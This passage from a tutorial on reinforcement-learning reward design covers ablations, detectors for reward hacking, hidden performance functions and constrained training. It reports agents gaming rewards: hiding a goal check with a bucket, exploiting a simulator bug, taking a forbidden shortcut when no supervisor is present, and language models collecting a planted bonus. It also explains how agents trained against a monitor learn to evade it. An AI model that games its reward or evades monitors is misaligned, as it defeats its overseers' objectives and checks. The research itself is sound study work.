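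*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives guidelines for choosing the number of runs and warns that the error rates of standard tests can be wrong when the data do not meet the tests' assumptions. Success rates often break those assumptions, because an agent tends to either learn the task or fail at it completely. When Hao trained agents with an algorithm called SAC, those given the full reward had an average safe success rate of 85.5 percent, against 99.2 percent for those trained without the safety terms. Two of the 20 full-reward agents reached the goal in fewer than half of their episodes, and the other 18 averaged 94.6 percent. The 85.5 percent average describes neither group, so the designer should look at every run.

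### Changed objectives and failed learning

Bad behaviour after an ablation can come from the reward or from the training, as in Jueng's pit exercise. If the bad behaviour is the best policy under the reduced reward, the removed term is essential. If the agents failed to find the best policy, the term may only have been helping them learn, and more training or a better algorithm might replace it.

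Ng gives a test for whether the simulator, the learning algorithm or the objective is at fault when a helicopter trained in a simulator flies worse than a human pilot. If the helicopter flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, the designer scores the human's flying and the learned policy on the training objective. If the human scores better, the learning algorithm failed to find a better policy. If the learned policy scores at least as well but flies worse, the objective is wrong.

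In an ablation, the policy trained on the full reward can replace the human pilot as the comparison. In the walking robot's table, the policy trained on each reward has the highest return under that reward, so there is no sign of failed learning. If the full-reward policy had scored 23 under the reward without the energy term, above the retrained policy's 22, the designer would know that the retraining had gone wrong. The test cannot prove that training succeeded, because there may be a better policy that is not in the table.

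Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a clear case of failed learning in *GRIDTOPIX*, where agents navigate to a given point in a building using camera images. Agents rewarded at each step for getting closer succeeded in 79 percent of episodes. Agents rewarded only for arriving succeeded in 0.2 percent and learned to give the stop command as their first action. This comparison alone would make the progress term look essential.

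But agents that saw a simple map instead of camera images learned from the arrival reward alone and succeeded 94 percent of the time. The researchers then trained camera agents, with the same network as before, to imitate the map agents, and these succeeded in 82 percent of episodes. A policy that usually arrives earns far more arrival reward than one that stops at once, so the reward still favoured navigating, and the first camera agents had not learned to do it.

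Jain and colleagues also tested penalties in a task where two agents carry a piece of furniture together, with a reward for delivering it but none for progress. The penalty was 0.02 points for a failed action and 0.1 for a failed attempt to coordinate. When they dropped the failed-action penalty, the success rate rose from 56 to 67 percent for map agents and from 25 to 45 percent for camera agents that imitated them. But dropping the failed-coordination penalty made training sample-inefficient, so the agents needed more experience to learn. The researchers consider that penalty critical for efficient learning because the two agents have to move together.

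The failed-action penalty looks harmful when judged by success alone. Jain and colleagues also report a score that multiplies each success by how efficiently the agents reached the goal. Without the penalty, this score fell from 19.2 to 17.0 out of 100 for the map agents, so the average efficiency of a successful episode fell from about 0.34 to 0.25. The table for this ablation omits the number of failed actions, which is what the penalty discourages. On a real robot, a failed action might be a bump against a wall, so a designer would want that count before removing the penalty permanently.

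In Hao's preliminary runs, before the main experiment, touching a pillar ended the episode, and agents trained without the safety terms reached a collision rate of 100 percent. Hao judged that a comparison with these agents would reflect their failure to learn, not the absence of the safety terms, and so let episodes continue after a collision.

The cause may be the same as for the car that learned to crash on the ring road. With the study's default weights, an agent that wandered for all 100 steps of an episode would lose 5 points from the step penalty alone, while one that collided would lose 0.2 points for the collision and then stop losing points. Reaching the goal would earn a 5-point bonus, so crashing was probably the easiest policy to find rather than the best one. Scoring a successful policy under the original rule would have shown whether it beat crashing.

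The new rule created a different weakness, because agents now lost little by passing through a pillar. Hao acknowledges that this partly explains why agents without the safety terms did so badly when the pillars were larger.

### Test conditions and combined changes

The main safety term in Hao's reward is a penalty that grows as the arm comes within 8 centimetres of a pillar. With pillars of the size used in training, agents with the safety terms had a safe success rate of 94.3 percent and agents without them 92.5 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, even with 30 agents in each group. But with pillars nearly twice as wide, the rate was 89.4 percent with the safety terms and 9.5 percent without them. A designer who tested only the training size would have concluded that the terms were useless.

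One raw measure did differ at the training size. The arm's closest approach to a pillar averaged 47.9 millimetres with the safety terms and 9.6 millimetres without them. The agents could not see the pillars, so they followed the same paths whatever the pillars' size, and a larger pillar filled the gap.

Hao's first ablation removed two terms at once, the proximity penalty and a penalty for rising above the pillars. To find out which one mattered, Hao trained another 30 agents without the proximity penalty but with the height penalty. These agents did not differ significantly from the ones that lacked both terms at any pillar size. The arm never rose above the pillars during testing, so the height penalty had no effect on the returns.

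Removing one term at a time can make two penalties that discourage the same behaviour both look dispensable, because removing either one alone changes little. With three penalties, testing every combination takes eight reward functions, or 80 runs with ten seeds each. Testing joint removal only for penalties that might overlap takes fewer runs.

In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw a careful conclusion from an ablation that combined two changes. They trained a language model to fix software bugs, giving it a second attempt whenever its first fix failed the tests. The training software penalised messages with invalid tool calls or malformed reasoning directly in the learning rule. Each piece of text has a number that controls how strongly training reinforces it, and the software overwrote that number with −5. The penalty was never part of the reward, so removing it did not change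 the reward scale.

In one variant, both attempts received the last attempt's result as their reward, so a failed fix earned credit if the next fix worked. In another, the researchers made the same change and also removed the penalties, and the success rate in training fell from 76.6 percent at step 28 to 2.3 percent at step 31. They conclude that the penalties help keep training stable when attempts share a reward, but they do not claim to have isolated the penalties' effect under every reward scheme.

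Measuring that effect in the main system would have required removing the penalties while each attempt kept its own result. The collapse was also observed in only one training run, which was not evaluated on the test problems. The three seeds behind the main results vary the model's answers at test time, not its training.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

An ablation shows what a term does for one algorithm with one choice of settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well such results carry over to other algorithms and settings. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, and many such rewards may suit only the algorithm the designer was using.

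Their test task was the grid with food and water that Muslimani and colleagues later gave to reward designers. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger, and repeated this with other settings. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of only 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

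Switching algorithms had a similar effect on 107 rewards written by experts. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, tau between the two rankings was between −0.08 and 0.13. On one of these rewards, agents averaged about 28 hunger-free steps out of 200 when trained with one algorithm and about 3 when trained with another. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because each reward's score was an average over only ten agents. But Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases with far more agents and still found significant differences.

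Booth and colleagues point out that if the designer adjusted the reward while part of an algorithm was in place, a drop in performance after removing that part may only show that the reward suited the old algorithm. The same problem arises when the designer removes a reward term, because the learning rate, discount factor and other weights were usually chosen with the term in place. Tuning both versions equally reduces this problem, and repeating the ablation with a second algorithm shows whether the result holds more widely. Hao used three algorithms, and at the largest pillar size the safety terms raised the safe success rate by 80 to 82 percentage points with each.

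Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food and water task. They classed 15 of 22 experts as having overfitted their reward, because a reward each had tried and discarded did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, since an average of four more hunger-free steps per episode was enough, even if the final reward did better with the other two algorithms.

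The experts' other errors were more serious. For 53 percent of them, the best policy under the final reward failed to solve the task in at least one layout of the grid. Of the rewards, 83 percent were sound when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent were when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave the agent 0.5 points for each step when it was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far from the water, the agent earned the most reward by staying in that state. An ablation in the easier layout would not have revealed this problem.

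### Rising reward and falling success

An ablation can also change a term's form instead of removing it. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* rewards a simulated robot for the change in its estimated progress, and one ablation rewarded the progress itself. The episode reward then kept rising while the success rate fell, which the paper attributes to some failed episodes earning a high reward.

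Suppose a robot holds an object at 90 percent progress for 400 steps without finishing the task. If the reward is progress itself, the robot collects 0.9 × 400 = 360 points. If the reward is the change in progress, with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot receives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 at each of those steps, so waiting slightly lowers its return.

If the researchers had stopped training near the peak of the success rate, they could have missed most of the harm. The designer should therefore train the ablation agents for as long as the final system will train.

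## Detecting a missing penalty when the true objective is not measured

A designer can run a reward ablation only on a term that someone has written down. If nobody thought of passenger comfort, no log contains a comfort score, and every return the designer can compute ignores comfort. The designer can still observe the return, the agent's actions, the states it visits and video of its behaviour, and may have a reference policy for comparison. None of these measures the harm directly, so the designer can use them only to identify policies that need a closer look.

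### Jumps in return and unusual trajectories

A sudden rise in return during training can mean that the agent has found a new way to earn reward, but this may be a real improvement. Harmful behavior can also increase without a sudden rise in return. When the delivery robot's collision weight fell from 7.2 to 7.0, the best return rose by only 0.04 while the collision rate rose fifteenfold.

Behaviour can give a clearer signal. In the Riverraid game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high return by exploiting a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. A log of the plane's position would have revealed this even though no reward term covered standing still. Speed, episode length, distance travelled and the frequency of each action are also easy to record,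 and a designer can plot them without knowing what might go wrong.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six automatic detectors and tests them on Atari games, simulated robots and small grid tasks. Two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so they cannot run when the true objective is not measured. The other four look for odd patterns in the reward signal, scores far outside the usual range, tampering with the reward code, and unusual sequences of actions. The action-sequence detector learns from normal episodes how likely each action is after the previous two, and flags an episode whose actions are much less likely than usual. It could easily miss the car that waits forever on the on-ramp, because a car that has been stopped for two steps usually stays stopped for a third.

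Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes to test the combined system. Of the episodes it flagged, 78.4 percent involved reward hacking, and it caught 81.7 percent of the hacked episodes. Two of its six detectors need the true objective, so the other four would probably do worse alone.

### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, for cases where the designer rarely or never observes the true reward. The detector receives a reference policy, which they call the trusted policy. People have checked that its true reward is acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector must then decide whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic. The benchmark works as follows:

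1. The researchers trained policies of many network sizes on flawed proxy rewards in the traffic and pandemic simulations.
2. They estimated each policy's true reward from 5 to 32 episodes. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing it with the others, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. The detector sees neither the true rewards nor the labels.
3. They chose a small or medium-sized network as the trusted policy, since those had reasonable true rewards and did not hack the proxy.
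4. They ran the unknown policy for 5 episodes in traffic or 32 in the pandemic simulation. Every tenth step in traffic, and every step in the pandemic, they took the state the unknown policy had reached and computed how likely each policy was to choose each action there.
5. They measured the distance between the two action distributions.
6. They combined the distances into one anomaly score, using either the mean or the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

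One of their two distance measures is the Hellinger distance. For a choice between separate actions, their formula is equivalent to

H = 1 − Σ √(p × q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action, and the sum covers all actions. H is 0 when the policies agree completely and 1 when they never choose the same action. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averages how far each distribution is from the midpoint between them.

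Suppose the careful delivery robot brakes at a corner with probability 0.9 and the fast one with probability 0.1. The distance between them at each corner is then H = 1 − (√0.09 + √0.09) = 0.4. If corners make up 10 of 100 steps and the robots agree elsewhere, the mean distance is 0.04 and the range is 0.4. A third robot is as safe as the careful one but steers slightly differently everywhere, with a distance of 0.05 at every step, so its mean is 0.05 and its range is 0. Judged by the mean, this harmless robot looks more suspicious than the fast one, while the range ranks them correctly. A robot that drove too fast at every step would have a high mean but a range near 0, so using the range would fail to flag it.

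### Scores on the benchmark

Pan and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent. Below 50 percent, the detector tends to score acceptable policies higher than problematic ones.

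| Flaw in the proxy reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, average speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
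| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. The pandemic task, where the proxy lacks a penalty, produced both the lowest score in the table and one of the highest. That task has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, which gives 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy to rank. The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence ranked 19 pairs correctly, and the range of the Hellinger distance ranked 37 correctly.

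Pan and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the robot example suggests one reason. The policies that ignored political cost tightened restrictions early. If they otherwise behaved much like the trusted policy, a few large disagreements would have widened the range while barely moving the mean. In the two tasks with a wrong weight, the differences may have been spread more evenly over the drive. A designer who doesn't know which penalty is missing can't predict which pattern will appear, so can't choose the right detector in advance.

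The second metric in the study, the maximum F-1 score, makes the detectors look better than they are. F-1 combines precision, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. In the first row of the table, all three detectors have a maximum F-1 of 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because precision would be 0.7 and recall 1. The researchers also picked each threshold after seeing labels that a designer would not have.

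### Distance in actions and distance in states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy under which the proxy and true rewards correlate. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation covers only the situations that the reference policy reaches, so a high proxy return elsewhere is weak evidence of good behaviour.

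Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by how often each combination of state and action occurs, rather than by the actions chosen in each state. The two comparisons can disagree. For example, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin every five minutes differs very little from a trusted policy at any one step, but over several hours the patient's glucose may drift to levels that the trusted policy would never have allowed. They use an extra neural network to estimate how far the states visited by one policy are from those visited by the other. They use this estimate to restrain the agent during training, which the next section covers as a repair method, but a designer could also compute it for a finished policy.

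### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors score higher, but on a different problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, such as corrupted observations and a stuck actuator, in a simulated spacecraft landing. As in Polynomaly, the best detector depends on the kind of anomaly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fifteen detectors in six environments, and the best has an average AUROC of 95.8 percent.

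These tests check whether conditions have changed from those the agent is used to. But an agent trained without a penalty can do harm in normal conditions. A detector that learned what is normal from that agent's own episodes would have nothing to flag, so the 95.8 percent cannot be compared with the scores on Polynomaly.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study a problem closer to a missing penalty. They trained a language model on scores from a second model acting as judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen unwanted feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the score both with the bonus (the proxy reward) and without it (the clean reward). In six of eight runs the model learned to collect the bonus, and the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off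 or fell.

Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could identify when the hacking began. They chose the first step at which both the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed a threshold. This step ranged from 68 to 478. They then gave a language model agent the training log, with each input, output and visible score but not the clean reward, and asked it to find the starting point.

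Hacking tended to begin earlier when the unwanted feature was already common in good answers. This finding is tentative because there were only six runs, but it would fit the delivery robot, where fast driving also delivers more packages. A designer can use the same method to test a detector by deleting a penalty known to matter, training an agent and checking whether the detector flags the omission. A detector that misses a known omission is not worth relying on, though an unknown one may look different.

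*SimHack* (2026) predicts, before a training run starts, when hacking will begin. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on five real runs with the same training settings. The method covers only hacking that researchers can already detect, so it does not help them notice harms nobody has thought of.

### Hidden performance functions

Researchers who build a test environment can write down the true objective and keep it out of the agent's reward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) did this for a set of small grid environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a performance function that is hidden from it. They call a task a specification problem if the reward and the performance function differ.

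In one of these tasks, the reward omits a penalty. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box blocks the shortest path. Pushing the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, gives a return of 45. Taking two more steps to push it sideways gives 43. The performance function subtracts 10 from the return if the box is in a corner, so the short route scores 35 and the longer one 43.

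Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms for a million steps. In four of the specification problems, both algorithms learned to earn high reward but scored low on performance. The agents ignored the box, moved back and forth on one tile of a race track to collect points, and took a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present. In a gardening task, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato plant look watered.

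Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to score agents on something they were never told, but reply that designers want agents to follow the spirit of an objective when its wording is flawed. This objection matters less when judging a reward function, because a bad result counts against the reward whether or not the agent is to blame. A more serious limitation is that each performance function fits only its own environment. Leike and colleagues also warn that such tests can reveal a problem but cannot show that there is none. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) applies a related idea more widely, planting exploits in existing environments so that a program can check whether an agent used them.

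Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran the gridworlds with language models. Before training, their four small models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, without the gap that appeared later. After training on the visible reward, the two largest earned about 22 points in the boat race, which would have looked like success to anyone who saw only that reward. Their hidden scores were near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

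A high hidden score can also be misleading. In a task that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, one large model had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.27. The model's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to pick up. It might well behave differently if it understood the tile, so a designer needs to look at trajectories as well as scores.

### Warnings of one bit

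People may recognise harm when they see it even if they could not have written a penalty for it. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Víctor Gallego tested how much an agent can learn from such judgements. A language model plans its moves in a gridworld, then receives its visible reward and one bit per step, set to 1 if the step was dangerous. It gets no explanation and no hidden score. In each of three rounds, it plays three episodes and then rewrites a short list of rules for itself. Its weights never change, so it carries only these rules forward.

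The comparison agent went through the same process but always received the message that there were no warnings. The table gives the median final scores of three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | With warnings: visible | With warnings: hidden | Without: visible | Without: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (the box) | 43 | 43 | 45 | 35 |
| Off switch | 42 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent supervisor | 27 | 25 | 37 | 17 |
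| Boat race | 10 | 20 | −5 | −10 |
| Whisky and Gold | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

In the first and third tasks, the agent without warnings had the higher visible reward and the lower hidden score, as one would expect when a penalty is missing. With warnings, the agent wrote rules, for example that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and from the west is safe. The absent supervisor result is uncertain because the hidden scores with warnings ranged from 17 to 41. In the boat race, the agent without warnings scored lower on both measures. This looks more like a failure to learn the task than the reward hacking Gallego describes, because the visible reward also fell.

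False alarms did limited damage on average. When half of the safe steps also triggered a warning, the mean hidden score fell by 15 percent, although it fell by 59 percent in the supervisor task. Gallego expects missed warnings to be worse but did not test them. They are the main worry when the penalty is unknown, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise a harm will never flag it. The experiment avoided this problem by computing the warnings from the hidden performance function. It shows that an agent can learn from a reliable observer who cannot explain the danger, but not how to find such an observer.

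### Watching what the agent does

Success rates are a common substitute for the true objective, and they can hide the same omissions as the return. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka, an earlier automated system, writes reward code with a language model and improves it using numerical results. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target, and the benchmark counted this as a success because the package arrived.

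The Reward Design Agent adds a model that can interpret video. The agent splits the instruction into subtasks, writes several candidate rewards and trains a policy on each. The video model then uses recordings of the policies to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. The agent revises the subtasks and the reward code based on these descriptions, and it repeats the cycle five times.

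In one cycle, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. The video model detected that the hands had no firm contact. The system then made the reward for moving the package forward proportional to the weaker hand's contact, a requirement that nobody had written into the reward before. On this task the system reached full success early, when its alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction, was only 0.30. Later cycles raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

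Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 on alignment and 0.42 on success. Eureka averaged 0.47 on alignment and had a slightly higher success rate. On twelve shorter tabletop tasks, their alignment scores were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.87. In an ablation on two tasks, adding video analysis to Eureka's method and a saved starting policy raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

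GPT-4.1 assigns the alignment score from video, as does the model that guides the design, so both may miss the same problems. Neither would detect motor strain or damage inside the package. The instruction also specified pushing the package and keeping contact with it. If it had specified only delivery, throwing the package might have passed. The method also needs a lot of compute, with 40 training runs for one humanoid task (eight candidates in each of five cycles).

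### Training against the detector

A designer who finds a working detector may want to subtract its score from the reward. Pan and colleagues warn that the agent will then optimise against the detector, which therefore has to withstand deliberate evasion. *hacktrace* (2026), discussing monitors for coding agents, says that training on a monitor's output changes the behaviour that the monitor must detect. If the delivery robot loses points for its mean distance from the careful policy, it can drive carefully at most corners and speed through the few that save the most time, which keeps the mean low but leaves some of the collisions.

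Using a detector to choose between finished policies favors the bad policies it misses, though less strongly than training against it does. Suppose a reward always produces bad policies and the detector misses one in ten of them. A designer who retrains until a policy passes will accept a bad one after ten runs on average. It is therefore safer to keep at least one detector out of both training and selection and use it only for a final check.

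*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) prepares an auditor for evasion by training it to recognise exploits as another policy searches for them in a fixed reward model. When the real policy trains, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious responses. This should help with exploits like the ones the first policy found, but the auditor is not trained on any others.

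### Policies that differ because they are better

A policy that is far from a reference policy behaves differently from it, but the difference may be an improvement. The trusted policies in Polynomaly are only acceptable, so the best policies must behave differently from them. In the task where average speed replaced commute time in the reward, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units, and two of the three detectors did little better than guessing. A policy that simple may drive so crudely that good and bad policies both look far from it. The pandemic policy that tightened restrictions early is even harder to classify, because a health official might prefer it to the trusted one.

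The score is therefore more useful for finding episodes to review than for accepting or rejecting a policy. The comparison records the distance at each sampled step, so the designer can sort the steps by distance and watch the moments where the two policies differ most. If the delivery robot's largest differences are all at corners, a reviewer will soon see that the robot no longer brakes there. The designer can then start counting collisions and run the ablation that was impossible before. If the reviewer prefers the new behaviour and further checks find nothing wrong, the new policy can replace the old one as the reference.

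## Restoring the penalty by weight, constraint or learned correction

How a designer should restore a missing penalty depends on what they know about the behavior it should discourage. A designer who can count collisions and decide how much to subtract for each can write the penalty back into the reward, but one who can only tell that the robot drives badly needs another method.

| What the designer has | Repair |
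|---|---|
| A measured cost and a fair price for it | Restore the penalty with a fixed weight |
| A measured cost and a limit on its average | Train under a constraint |
| A measured cost and a rule for every episode | Cap the cost or use a monitor |
| No measure, but people who can judge episodes | Learn a correction from their judgments |
| No measure or judges, but an acceptable policy | Keep the new policy close to it |

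### A fixed weight

A fixed weight works well when the thing being penalised has a known price. If a delivery earns 2 dollars and the agent gets one reward point for it, and a kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents, the weight on energy should be 0.1 points per kilowatt-hour. Collisions rarely have an agreed price, so designers usually train agents at several weights and keep the weight that gives the best behaviour.

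An older experiment shows how this search can fail. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced puzzle levels for studying side effects. The levels follow the Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so damage from one careless move can spread. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal square, 1 for each red cell it removes and 1 for reaching the exit. Fragile green patterns are often in the way, and the reward does not depend on them. The benchmark measures side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing.

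*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, describes a sweep of penalty weights in three SafeLife tasks. In pattern removal, small weights had little effect on safety or performance. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to near zero because the agents gave up on the task. In between, both safety and performance suffered, so no weight gave a good compromise.

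In pattern creation, every agent in the sweep scored below 0, the score of an agent that stands still for all 1,000 steps. The score adds 75 points per unit of reward and up to 25 for speed, and subtracts 200 per unit of side effects. In navigation, the agents could reach the exit through a fragile green region or a robust yellow one that recovers from damage. Larger penalty weights reduced the damage, but the agents did not reliably choose the yellow region at any weight.

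The delivery robot example suggests why agents learn to do nothing. A robot that stays in its dock earns 0. The fast policy returns 8 − 0.30w, which falls below 0 when the weight w exceeds about 27, while the careful policy stays above 0 until the weight reaches 300. At a weight of 50, careful driving is the best policy, but an agent that has only learned to drive fast gets −7 for driving and 0 for standing still, so it may stop moving before it discovers careful driving. The SafeLife agents were probably in a similar position, since they never learned to finish the task without damage.

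Raising the weight further would not help such an agent, which first has to learn the safe behaviour, for example from demonstrations.

The way a designer measures side effects can also encourage inaction. Some side-effect penalties compare each new state with the state that would have followed if the agent had stopped acting. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that for an agent driving a moving car, such a penalty could make letting go of the wheel the least disruptive choice. Comparing with the starting state avoids this, but it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

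A fixed weight also doesn't specify how much of the penalized quantity is acceptable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is often the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a weight that closely met this target took seven full training runs. They add that lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. In reinforcement learning, the resulting higher return can make the change look like progress.

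### A limit on the average cost

If the designer knows the highest acceptable cost but not its price, they can state the limit directly. The constrained problem is to find the policy with the highest task return T whose expected cost C is at most d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to solve it, which replaces the limit with an adjustable weight:

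maximise over policies, and minimise over w ≥ 0, the quantity T − w(C − d)

If a policy breaks the limit, C − d is positive, and a large enough w makes the quantity as low as we like. If the policy respects the limit, the lowest value is T, at w = 0. The best policy for this problem is therefore the best one that respects the limit.

In practice, the software alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and updating the weight:

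new w = max(0, w + η(C − d))

Here C is the cost measured in recent episodes and η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is under the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the weight as a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose the delivery robot may collide in at most 5 percent of its episodes. The careful policy collides in 2 percent and the fast one in 30 percent. If the robot uses the fast policy in a share q of its episodes, its collision rate is 0.02 + 0.28q, which reaches 0.05 at q = 0.107. The best solution is therefore to use the fast policy in about 11 percent of episodes, for a task return of 6 + 2 × 0.107, or about 6.2. The penalty weight that corresponds to this limit is the threshold of about 7.1, at which the two policies have equal penalized returns.

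No fixed weight reliably produces this mixture, because the robot switches completely from one policy to the other at a threshold weight, and at that weight every mixture is equally good. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best constrained policy. The best policy may have to act at random, but according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), it needs to do so in no more states than there are constraints. The delivery robot could make its one random choice at the dock before it sets off.

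The table shows the update rule with η = 10, assuming that the agent finds the best policy for the current weight in every round.

| Round | Weight | Policy | Collision rate | T − wC | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 30% | 8.00 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | Fast | 30% | 7.25 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | Fast | 30% | 6.50 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | Careful | 2% | 5.85 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 7.2 | Careful | 2% | 5.86 | −0.3 |
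| 6 | 6.9 | Fast | 30% | 5.93 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 9.4 | Careful | 2% | 5.81 | −0.3 |

The weight then keeps oscillating around 7.1, and the robot drives fast in about one round in nine. Over many rounds the average collision rate settles at 5 percent, as the designer asked. But the final agent is either the careful one or the fast one, depending on when training stops. Between rounds 5 and 6, the penalised return rises slightly while the collision rate goes from 2 to 30 percent, so the designer should plot T and C separately.

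Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem of the final policy by including the weight in the agent's observed state and continuing to update it while the agent is in use. They prove that this method samples actions from the best constrained policy. The robot would make eight or nine careful trips, then a fast one, and repeat.

Real training changes the policy more gradually, but the weight still swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that these swings make agents break the limit during training. The usual rule responds only to the accumulated excess cost. They dampened the swings by adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change, a standard method in control engineering.

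*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the formula used to choose the penalty weight w. For a fixed policy with cost C and cost limit d, the part of the formula that depends on w is w(d − C), which is linear in w. It is lowest at w = 0 if the policy respects the limit and at the largest allowed weight if it does not, so the ideal weight jumps between these extremes even when the cost is measured perfectly. Adding a squared term in w makes the ideal weight change smoothly.

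A single weight also penalises speed equally everywhere, although the delivery robot needs a heavy speed penalty at corners and a light one in an empty corridor. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network that sets a separate weight for each state. However, this network can over-penalise safe places near a hazard, and it can lose a valid penalty once the agent stops visiting the hazard.

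A constraint on the average lets the agent use its whole allowance. If the true penalty for a collision is 50 points, the 11 percent mixture has a full return of 6.2 − 50 × 0.05, or 3.7, compared with 5 for always driving carefully. A constraint is a poor substitute for a penalty when every collision matters. It also doesn't limit the risk of any individual trip. In the mixture, the fast trips cause about 64 percent of the collisions, and anyone in the corridor during one of them faces a 30 percent risk of a crash.

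Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit met during training may not hold on new data. The designer should therefore test the final policy on new episodes. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the collision rate is below 5 percent takes at least 59 test episodes, even if none has a collision.

### Limits that hold in every episode

Some limits have to hold on every trip. *Saute RL* (2022) adds information to the state, aiming for policies that respect the limit in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. A robot with an energy allowance, for example, could see how much is left and slow down before it runs out. A 5 percent collision limit can't be applied to each trip in this way, because a single trip either has a collision or does not.

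Osei's cleaning robot, which hid dirt under a rug when trained on the sensor alone, shows what a cap can guarantee when the designer measures the right cost. The robot's proxy return equals its true return plus the cost, so subtracting the cost with a weight of 1 gives exactly the number of deliveries for any policy and episode.

Osei used a weight of 2, which gives the number of deliveries minus the cost. With a weight w below 1, covering a patch still earns 1 − w points. If the robot had time either to deliver two patches or to cover four, it would earn 2 points for delivering and 4(1 − w) for covering, so covering would earn more at any weight below 0.5.

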